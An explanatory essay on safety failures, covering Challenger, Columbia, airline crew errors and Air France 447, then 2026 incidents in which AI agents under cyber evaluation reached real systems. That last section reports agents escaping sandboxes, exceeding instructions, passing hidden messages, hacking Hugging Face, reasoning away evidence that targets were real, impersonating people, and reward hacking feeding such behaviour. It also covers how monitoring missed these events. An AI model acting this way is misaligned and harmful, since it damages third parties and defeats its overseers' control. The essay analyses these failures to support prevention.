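Every cold flight had damage, compared with about one in six warm flights. A list of damaged flights shows how many times damage occurred at each temperature but not the risk, which also depends on how many flights came back undamaged. The table leaves out one warm flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

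If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after the results were known. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure in the field joints to 200 psi, which could have caused some of the damage. But among the 15 flights with that higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warm ones did.

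In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used these data to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. For each of 23 flights, they took the joint temperature and the number of damaged primary rings among the six in the field joints. As one part of the estimate, they used logistic regression to fit a curve for the probability of ring damage at each temperature. The estimated probability of catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

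These figures are rough because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and no data could confirm the curve at that temperature. But if the true risk was close to 13%, Challenger would probably have returned safely. Managers could then have cited that flight the next time an engineer objected to the cold.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data, blames the engineers for not charting the danger more convincingly. Tog goes further in *Tog on Software Design*, claiming that Tufte's own chart would have saved the astronauts by removing every manager's doubts.

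Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, reject Tufte's criticism. They point out that the engineers did recommend against the launch, because the forecast temperature was far outside their experience. The engineers had also asked for the data they needed to explain the leak on 51-C but had not received it. They had told their managers and NASA that further flights could end in catastrophe. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the memos from 1985 support him on this last point.

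Tufte's criticism seems partly right. A plot of all the flights would have answered the objection about 61-A by showing that damage was unusual in warm weather and had occurred on every cold flight. But the managers already had a clear recommendation from the head of engineering and rejected it because the engineers could not prove their case. A chart whose coldest point was 53°F could not have proved what would happen at 31°F. It might have changed some minds, but Tog has no basis for being certain that it would have.

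### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission also held that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That view encouraged the belief that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

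Vaughan disagrees and regards the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. Much of the evidence supports her. Hardy refused to go against Thiokol's advice, which would be strange if he wanted to launch whatever the risk. Marshall's managers apparently believed they had a wide margin against erosion, and several of Thiokol's own staff had treated the problem as manageable only weeks earlier. A manager who expected the joint to fail would have gained little by launching that day.

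Gradual acceptance explains why Mulloy found a certain amount of damage normal, but it explains less well why Lund presented a recommendation against launching on the evening of 27 January and then abandoned it within hours. The only new argument was about how much damage a ring could survive. Customer pressure and the reversed burden of proof seem to have changed his decision more than any new knowledge did. This was a failure of the fifth of the six conditions, that pressures permit action.

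The managers' confidence in the shuttle's safety may also have made it easier to dismiss the warning. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. He pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

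Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but only about 1 in 4,000 if the risk is 1 in 100,000. A single accident cannot establish the true rate, but it makes the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 very hard to believe.

Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's conclusion that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". He thought officials had also fooled themselves about what the repeated erosion meant. Erosion was a sign that the joint was not working as designed, so each safe return was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

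NASA had also resisted the kind of analysis that could have tested its managers' confidence. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that this resistance contributed to the accident, and quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything".

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA understood exactly how the joint had failed. It redesigned the boosters, and shuttles flew 87 times before another crew died. Understanding the accident therefore helped prevent a repeat of the same failure.

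Some people doubted that NASA had changed enough in other ways. Boisjoly argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had properly reconsidered how it assessed risk. NASA invited a risk analyst to study the shuttle in 1988. The analyst's article, *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recalls that the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts were worried about the heat-resistant tiles, which is why the analyst chose to study them.

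On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up over Texas as it returned from a 16-day mission, and all seven crew members died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam about the size of a briefcase had come off the external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing, where the heat shield was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. The foam made a hole that let in hot gas when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere.

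Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights. The shuttle's designers had not meant the heat shield to withstand foam strikes, but the crews had always returned safely. As had happened with the O-rings, managers came to see this departure from the design as normal, and they treated the damage as a matter for repairs between flights.

Engineers noticed the strike while Columbia was in orbit. According to bad.technology's *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry*, they asked for satellite or ground-based images of the damage, and the request was refused. Their position was rather like Boisjoly's, because without the images they could not find out how serious the damage was or show that it was serious. Better information might not have saved the crew, since any repair or rescue would have been difficult and risky, but it would at least have given NASA a reason to look for one.

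The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the management of the shuttle programme was as much a cause of the accident as the foam strike. It found that NASA had lost both Challenger and Columbia partly because its organisational system failed. The Board traced flawed decisions in both cases through NASA's culture and safety organisation to political and budget choices by the White House, Congress and the agency's leaders. The news report *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists some of the causes the Board named, including years of limited resources, schedule pressure, and a habit of treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was still developmental.

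Before both accidents, NASA had years of evidence that a part was not behaving as its designers intended, and managers treated the safe flights as a reason to continue. This parallel is strong, although investigators who look for parallels between two accidents are likely to find some, and hindsight makes the foam strike look more alarming than it did at the time. Engineers could not have predicted what foam would do to a wing from NASA's detailed knowledge of O-rings. But the more general lesson that repeated damage needs an explanation, even when every crew has returned safely, would have applied to both problems.

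The Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would not keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International. The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority, and cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a model.

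## Airline accidents with experienced crews

Airline pilots sometimes have less than a minute to respond to an emergency, while Thiokol's engineers had an evening to argue about launching in the cold and NASA had about two weeks to find out what damage the foam had done to Columbia's wing. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, so their accidents are a good test of how far practice protects people who have little time to think.

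### Nineteen accidents blamed on crews

In *The Limits of Expertise*, a study for NASA published as a book in 2007, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) reviewed the 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that the National Transportation Safety Board had attributed mainly to crew error. To guard against hindsight bias, they asked why any airline crew in the same situation, knowing only what the accident crew knew, might have been vulnerable to the same errors, rather than starting from what the crew should have done.

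They sorted the errors into six overlapping clusters.

| Cluster | Example |
|---|---|
| Slips and oversights in well-practised tasks, in normal conditions | Forgetting to reset the altimeters at 18,000 feet |
| Slips and oversights in well-practised tasks, in difficult conditions | Forgetting to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake, while landing in a thunderstorm (Little Rock, 1999) |
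| Poor execution of an emergency procedure in difficult conditions | Missing a step of an engine-fire checklist in heavy turbulence (an illustration, not one of the 19 accidents) |
| Inadequate response to a rare situation for which pilots have no training | Reacting to a false stall warning just after the nose lifted for take-off (New York, 1992) |
| Judgement in an ambiguous situation | Taking off without removing ice from the aircraft (Cleveland, 1991) |
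| Departure from explicit guidance | Landing from an approach that was far too high and fast (Burbank, 2000) |

In nearly two thirds of the accidents, the crew had to respond rapidly. Such emergencies are so rare that they surprise the crew, and they leave no time to reason from a mental model. Pilots need an automatic response, which they can have only for situations they have practised.

In these accidents, several small problems usually combined. In 1995 an airliner approaching Bradley airport in Connecticut hit trees 310 feet below the lowest altitude it should have descended to. Air pressure was changing quickly, the control tower had closed because of a broken window, and the approach controller had not passed on a new altimeter setting. The altimeter was wrong by 170 feet, including 70 feet from the crew's own error. The autopilot mode they had chosen could also let the aircraft sink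 130 feet in turbulence. On a calm day, the same 70-foot error would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Plan continuation bias at Little Rock

Plan continuation bias, which pilots call "press-on-itis", is the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have changed. Berman and Dismukes report in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation that it was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents.

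On 1 June 1999 the crew of American Airlines Flight 1420 knew that a thunderstorm might reach Little Rock, Arkansas, before they did. As they approached, controllers reported shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility. The crew accepted a different runway to suit the wind. They tried a short visual approach to arrive sooner, then switched to an instrument approach when the weather worsened. Each step was a reasonable way to reach the runway, but the crew did not reconsider whether to land.

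Seconds before touchdown, the captain lost sight of the runway in the rain, then saw it again. The ground-proximity system warned twice that the aircraft was sinking too fast. The first officer thought of telling the captain to go around (climb away and try again), but if he said it, he spoke too softly for anyone to hear. The crew had forgotten to arm the spoilers, so the aircraft braked poorly. It left the runway at high speed and crashed, killing 11 people, including the captain.

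Berman and Dismukes trace the bias to three factors acting together. First, the information came in fragments over many minutes, and for part of that time the aircraft's weather radar was pointing away from the storm. Second, a person who expects a situation to be manageable is less likely to notice signs that it no longer is. Third, airlines want flights to be punctual and cheap as well as safe. A go-around means certain delay and expense, while landing carries only a very small chance of disaster, and people tend to gamble when faced with such a choice.

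Pilots who bend the rules and land safely may gradually accept larger risks, much as NASA's managers accepted eroded O-rings. But the shuttle's managers had months between flights to reconsider. Continuing a difficult approach creates more work, which takes up the attention the crew needs to notice that the plan is failing. The Little Rock pilots had also been awake for more than 16 hours.

For this reason Berman and Dismukes want crews to discuss, while they still have time, what would show that their assumptions were wrong. They also want airlines to turn guidelines about abandoning an unstable approach into firm rules. With a firm rule, a tired crew close to the ground no longer has to weigh the risks.

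### What the study could not compare

Dismukes and colleagues had no comparison group of crews who did the same things and landed safely. They acknowledge that little is known about whether the accident crews behaved unusually, and that no data show what percentage of pilots would cope with the rarest emergencies. Berman and Dismukes still conclude that almost all experienced pilots in the same position would have been vulnerable to similar errors. This may well be true, but "vulnerable" could mean that half of all crews would fail, or one in a thousand.

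Other evidence suggests that risky approaches were fairly common. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that airliners quite often flew through storm cells on their way in to land. Another analysis, which Dismukes and colleagues cite, found that more than 1% of 16,000 flights arrived with too much speed or height, made unstable approaches and exceeded landing limits. Airline crashes are so rare that nearly all of these 160 or more flights must have ended safely, so the crews who crashed were probably not a reckless minority. But nobody compared the accident rates of stable and unstable approaches, so it is unclear how much an unstable approach adds to the risk.

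### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 allows a better comparison, because other crews had encountered the same fault and survived. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June when it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took nearly two years to recover its flight recorders. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, then reconstructed the flight.

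The captain had 10,988 flying hours. He had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, which was normal on such a long flight. The co-pilot in the left seat had 6,547 hours, including 4,479 on this type of aircraft. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 2,936 hours and 807 on the type.

Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so that computers can calculate airspeed. When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched from their normal mode, in which computers stop a pilot from stalling this aircraft, to a version of alternate law that lacked this protection.

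A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The smooth flow over the wing breaks down and the wing loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. At high altitude an airliner cruises quite close to the angle at which it stalls, so the pilot has to move the controls gently.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up |
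| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds without a break |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain comes back as the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

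The flying pilot's first inputs were abrupt and excessive, and within seconds the aircraft was climbing steeply. It rose from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, and such a climb reduces speed. An aircraft flying at 240 metres per second that gains 900 metres solely by converting speed into height loses about 40 metres per second, a sixth of its speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

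When the stall warning came back, he applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. Just over a minute later, the angle of attack was around 40 degrees. BEA thought only an exceptionally determined crew with a good grasp of the situation might still have recovered by then. The pilots had four minutes before impact, but much less time in which an ordinary crew could have saved the aircraft.

### Knowing about stalls and recognising this one

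All three pilots knew what a stall was. Pilots learn to recover from one in their first hours of flying lessons, and Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight. Within the previous year, they had also practised in a simulator how to fly with unreliable airspeed readings. Yet none of them mentions a stall on the cockpit recording.

The two co-pilots' training differed from what they faced on Flight 447. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in sessions where they expected the warning and knew what to do next. In the airspeed exercise, the readings disagreed and no other messages appeared. On Flight 447, a series of fault messages filled the screen, and none indicated that the airspeed readings were wrong. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

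Other cues were misleading:

- The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then returned with an instruction to climb.
- The aircraft shook, as it does close to a stall, but the pilots' training had linked shaking with flying too fast as well. The flying pilot later said he had the impression they had speed, reduced the thrust and tried to extend the air brakes.
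- When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling the nose back up.

The BEA could only infer what the pilots were thinking. The flying pilot may have believed the aircraft could not stall, which was nearly true in the normal mode. If so, he knew about the protection but did not realise he had lost it. This was a failure to know the limits of one's barriers, the second of the six conditions for control. The fourth condition, that the present state is visible in time, was partly met. The warning was loud and correct, but the pilots had no display of the angle of attack and little reason to believe the warning over everything else they saw.

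The same lack of understanding caused several safeguards to fail at once. The safety plan assumed that after such a fault a crew would steady the aircraft, diagnose the problem, and then carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which calls for holding a known nose angle and thrust. This crew never steadied the aircraft, so they could not diagnose the problem, and without a diagnosis they did not look for the procedure. The BEA described this as a "common failure mode".

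### How seventeen other crews responded

The BEA compared reports from seventeen events similar to Flight 447 and found that those crews also had difficulty analysing the situation. They rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and some did not see why it applied. Many noticed the stall warning but thought it inconsistent with the situation. The BEA concluded that other crews could well fail to respond to the first, brief warning, as the Flight 447 pilots had.

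Crews who survived also failed to use the procedure or doubted the warning, so those failures alone do not explain the crash of Flight 447. The more important difference seems to be that the flying pilot kept pulling the nose up. The investigators could explain his first pull fairly easily by surprise and by a display that wrongly showed a loss of about 300 feet. They had several possible explanations for why he kept pulling, but could not confirm any of them.

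The seventeen events also showed that the procedure was not a reliable safeguard, which the industry could have discovered before 2009. Airlines, Airbus and regulators had studied the icing of the probes, but they were reassured that a procedure existed and did not notice how seldom crews used it. Air France was already replacing the probes with a newer model and had modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

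### The appeal verdict of 2026

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. After an appeal trial that opened in September 2025, the Paris appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. Both companies said they would appeal, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

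The appeals court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted. Air France was accused of not providing training for iced-up probes, and Airbus of being slow to warn airlines about the fault.

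This does not contradict the finding that the pilots stalled the aircraft, because a pilot's error can be a cause of a crash while his employer is legally responsible for leaving him unprepared. The BEA's task was to explain the accident and prevent another, and by law it does not assign blame. The judges had to decide whether the companies' failures were crimes that led to the deaths.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

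The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the co-pilots' predicament in general terms 26 years earlier. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, but she also had pilots in mind. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance, which are mostly routine. They leave the human operator to watch the machine and to deal with whatever they could not foresee.
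2. People lose skills that they do not use. An expert who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner, and recalls what he knows about the process more slowly.
3. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. When an alarm sounds, the operator may not know what state the process is in, and he needs time to find out.
4. The machine gives up control when something has gone wrong, so the operator has to take unusual action quickly, which requires more skill than routine work did.

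The operator therefore handles the hardest cases with the least practice. Better automation makes these cases rarer, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by controlling the process by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience.

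The co-pilot flying Flight 447 had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Ten minutes of hand flying around each of these would have come to less than six hours, all at low altitude. Bainbridge's second premise fits him less well, because neither co-pilot had ever trained in flying an airliner by hand at high altitude. They had never had the chance to acquire this skill, so it could not have faded.

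### Evidence on the loss of flying skill

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The result supports Bainbridge's second premise, but the researchers did not assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

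In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, even though many said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but if the finding is right, more hand-flying alone would not have prepared the crew of Flight 447 to diagnose their problem.

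In a more recent medical study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and the patients or workload may have changed over the same months, but the result suggests that practised people can lose some of a skill within months of getting automated help.

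These studies suggest that pilots quite likely lose skill under automation, although their findings differ on which skills suffer most. None of the studies measured whether this loss leads to more accidents.

### Is automated flying still safer?

Flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated it, as defenders of automation point out. This is a good reason not to go back to flying by hand, although engines, navigation, weather forecasting and training improved over the same period. Accident files also leave out the flights on which an autopilot prevented a tired pilot's mistake.

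Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this reply. Suppose automation cuts the number of dangerous situations that crews must resolve to a tenth, but lack of practice doubles their chance of failing in each one. Accidents would still fall to a fifth of their earlier number. But a crew in such a situation would be twice as likely to fail as crews were before automation, and practice could reduce that risk without requiring crews to give up the autopilot.

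The BEA recommended that Europe's regulator require regular exercises in flying by hand close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked the European and American regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, so that pilots had a second way to check a stall warning. Training pilots for surprise is harder because, as the investigators noted, pilots in simulator sessions more or less know which failures are coming. An exercise can therefore teach them the right response without showing whether they would think of it on a real flight.

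## AI developers whose own agents reached outside systems in 2026

When AI developers tested how well their models could break into computers, they relied on keeping the tests separate from real systems to prevent harm. In 2026, several developers discovered that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations.

The models were running as AI agents, taking actions through software tools over many steps, such as running code and then acting on the result. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should keep their actions from affecting anything outside. In a common security test, an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers want to know what the model itself can do, so they leave out many of the filters and monitors they attach to the public version.

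### What the developers already knew

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had named the hazard in its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists among its priorities ensuring that the company's models "do not autonomously cause harm". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against the company on 16 November 2026.

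OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes one of the company's own models, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and then posted them on a public website.

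OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the model's failures. It also added a monitor that followed whole sessions instead of single actions, then restored limited access. It concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they also need to monitor models closely and be able to stop them. On the day OpenAI published this advice, its investigators traced a break-in at another company to OpenAI's own agents, which had been running without that kind of monitoring.

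### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents obtained passwords and other credentials and took a limited amount of private data while looking for answers to a security test. California's lawsuit alleges that about 1,200 agents coordinated their work and that nearly 700 of them acted against Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

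OpenAI had relied on a sandbox it had tested and validated. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they could install programs from a software store that many of them shared. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June alert is an allegation in the lawsuit, reported by Infobae.

| Date | Event | Response at OpenAI |
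|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents begin to leave one another messages in the store, and one reaches the internet | A team notices such activity in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a search for weaknesses | Staff take it for part of the evaluation and carry on |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy agent activity puts the store out of action | Security staff rebuild it and restart the tests |
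| 8 to 13 July | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | None until 19 July |
| 19 to 21 July | A security alert reports unusual use of credentials | Staff begin stopping the tests, trace the attack to their own agents and announce it |

The team that noticed the agents' messages in May had the most important information, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not receive it. The leaders saw a security problem in one service and repaired it. Rebuilding the store also unintentionally wiped the messages. As at Chernobyl, the people who decided to continue lacked knowledge that others had, but here the warning only had to pass between teams in the same company.

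The 27 June alert, if the lawsuit describes it correctly, shows a problem specific to this kind of test. The agents' task was to find weaknesses in software, so an alert that they were doing so was easy to dismiss as expected behavior. Staff could not tell from the alert alone whether the agents were attacking the practice target or the sandbox around it.

OpenAI already monitored its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it tested its monitors on the records, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

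The test's design made the incident more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. The agents kept searching even after most had found the hidden text, because they had read that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

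Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says it found out through its own alert of 19 July. But according to the lawsuit, OpenAI's account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

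METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, also investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings of May and June, and most of what the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic, Meta and the tests run by Irregular

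OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a contractor that assesses AI models for several developers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that the connection was open. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public three days later. The two affected organisations it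 could reach had not noticed anything.

After testing, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Checking the network connection before the tests began could have exposed the fault immediately.

Anthropic's full review missed an incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a set that its first search had overlooked. According to Anthropic's later report, the set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records.

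In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also paused all changes to its training environments that month, for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A test full of fictional targets had seemed low-risk because nothing inside it was real, but that judgment did not account for what an agent could do if it got outside.

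Meta disclosed a similar incident about a week after Anthropic. A spokesperson for Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, said the same problem in the environment had caused Meta's incident, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Irregular had also run the environment for a test in which an OpenAI model reached outside systems, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the company said this was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated cyber action.

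### Is the shared contractor a common cause?

One mistake at Irregular, a contractor they shared, exposed three competing developers, each with its own security staff. Developers who share a supplier should expect to share its errors. But EDRM points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack or in a separate incident involving the AI model Kimi. Hiring a different contractor would therefore not have prevented the largest of these incidents.

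Strictly, though, a common-cause failure needs several barriers to defeat, and Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Other barriers were possible, but the belief that the environment was closed had weakened each of them:

- Anthropic left out the filters that would have blocked the attacks, which was safe only if the environment was closed.
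- Neither company watched the tests closely enough as they ran to notice the open connection.
- The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but did not tell them to stay off the internet.

The prompt did not keep the models out of real systems, and its false statement that they had no internet access gave them a reason to treat those systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

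OpenAI had left out filters and monitors for the same reason, though Irregular was not involved. The belief that the sandbox would contain the agents is therefore the common cause that best fits both companies, and most of their other precautions depended on it.

### Configuration errors, or a hazard nobody fully understood?

One interpretation is that people who knew better made ordinary mistakes. Irregular's account supports this interpretation, and Anthropic initially took the same view. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. California accuses OpenAI of the same kind of mistake. In its lawsuit, the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without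 proper oversight.

The lawsuit also blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but there is some other evidence of pressure. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* relays a Reuters report, based on five people familiar with the matter, that security concerns had reached OpenAI's executives and board. Reuters's sources said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Anthropic says that by the spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them.

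On the other reading, the experts did not yet understand how their agents would behave. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic, a view he rejects. According to CyberScoop, though, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. It found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It believes that the secret messages grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, but nobody had intended the habit to spread to agents working alone.

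By 31 August Anthropic had moved closer to this view. It still blamed poor operational security, but added two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to solve a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier reports on its models.

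In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 at first identified the internet as real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was simulated. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had already broken in. This could mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

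The agents' behavior in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute is harder to explain as a configuration error, because the institute had given them internet access on purpose. ComplexDiscovery's version of the EDRM analysis reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain public software. The institute found no resulting harm, and no model escaped its sandbox.

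Anthropic has also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn a reward by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its sandbox, while the same model before that training and several public models misbehaved less. Flawed training can therefore produce such behaviour. Anthropic suspects that it played some part in the real incidents, but the experiment does not show how much it contributed.

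Each reading explains a different part of what happened. Errors of configuration and communication explain how Anthropic's models reached the internet and why both companies were slow to notice, but not why agents that had got out then attacked strangers' computers. The developers knew that models sometimes behaved like this, but not how often or how far it would go, and apparently nobody expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack together.

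They still knew enough to act, because checking a network connection or switching on an existing monitor does not require a theory of why a model cheats. OpenAI's sandbox is a harder case, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI had at least tested its barrier, which nobody had done with Karen Wetterhahn's glove. But a sandbox that had held less persistent models was not necessarily strong enough for one that kept trying.

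### More incidents come to light

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents had obtained no private information there, but that OpenAI warned the agencies. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

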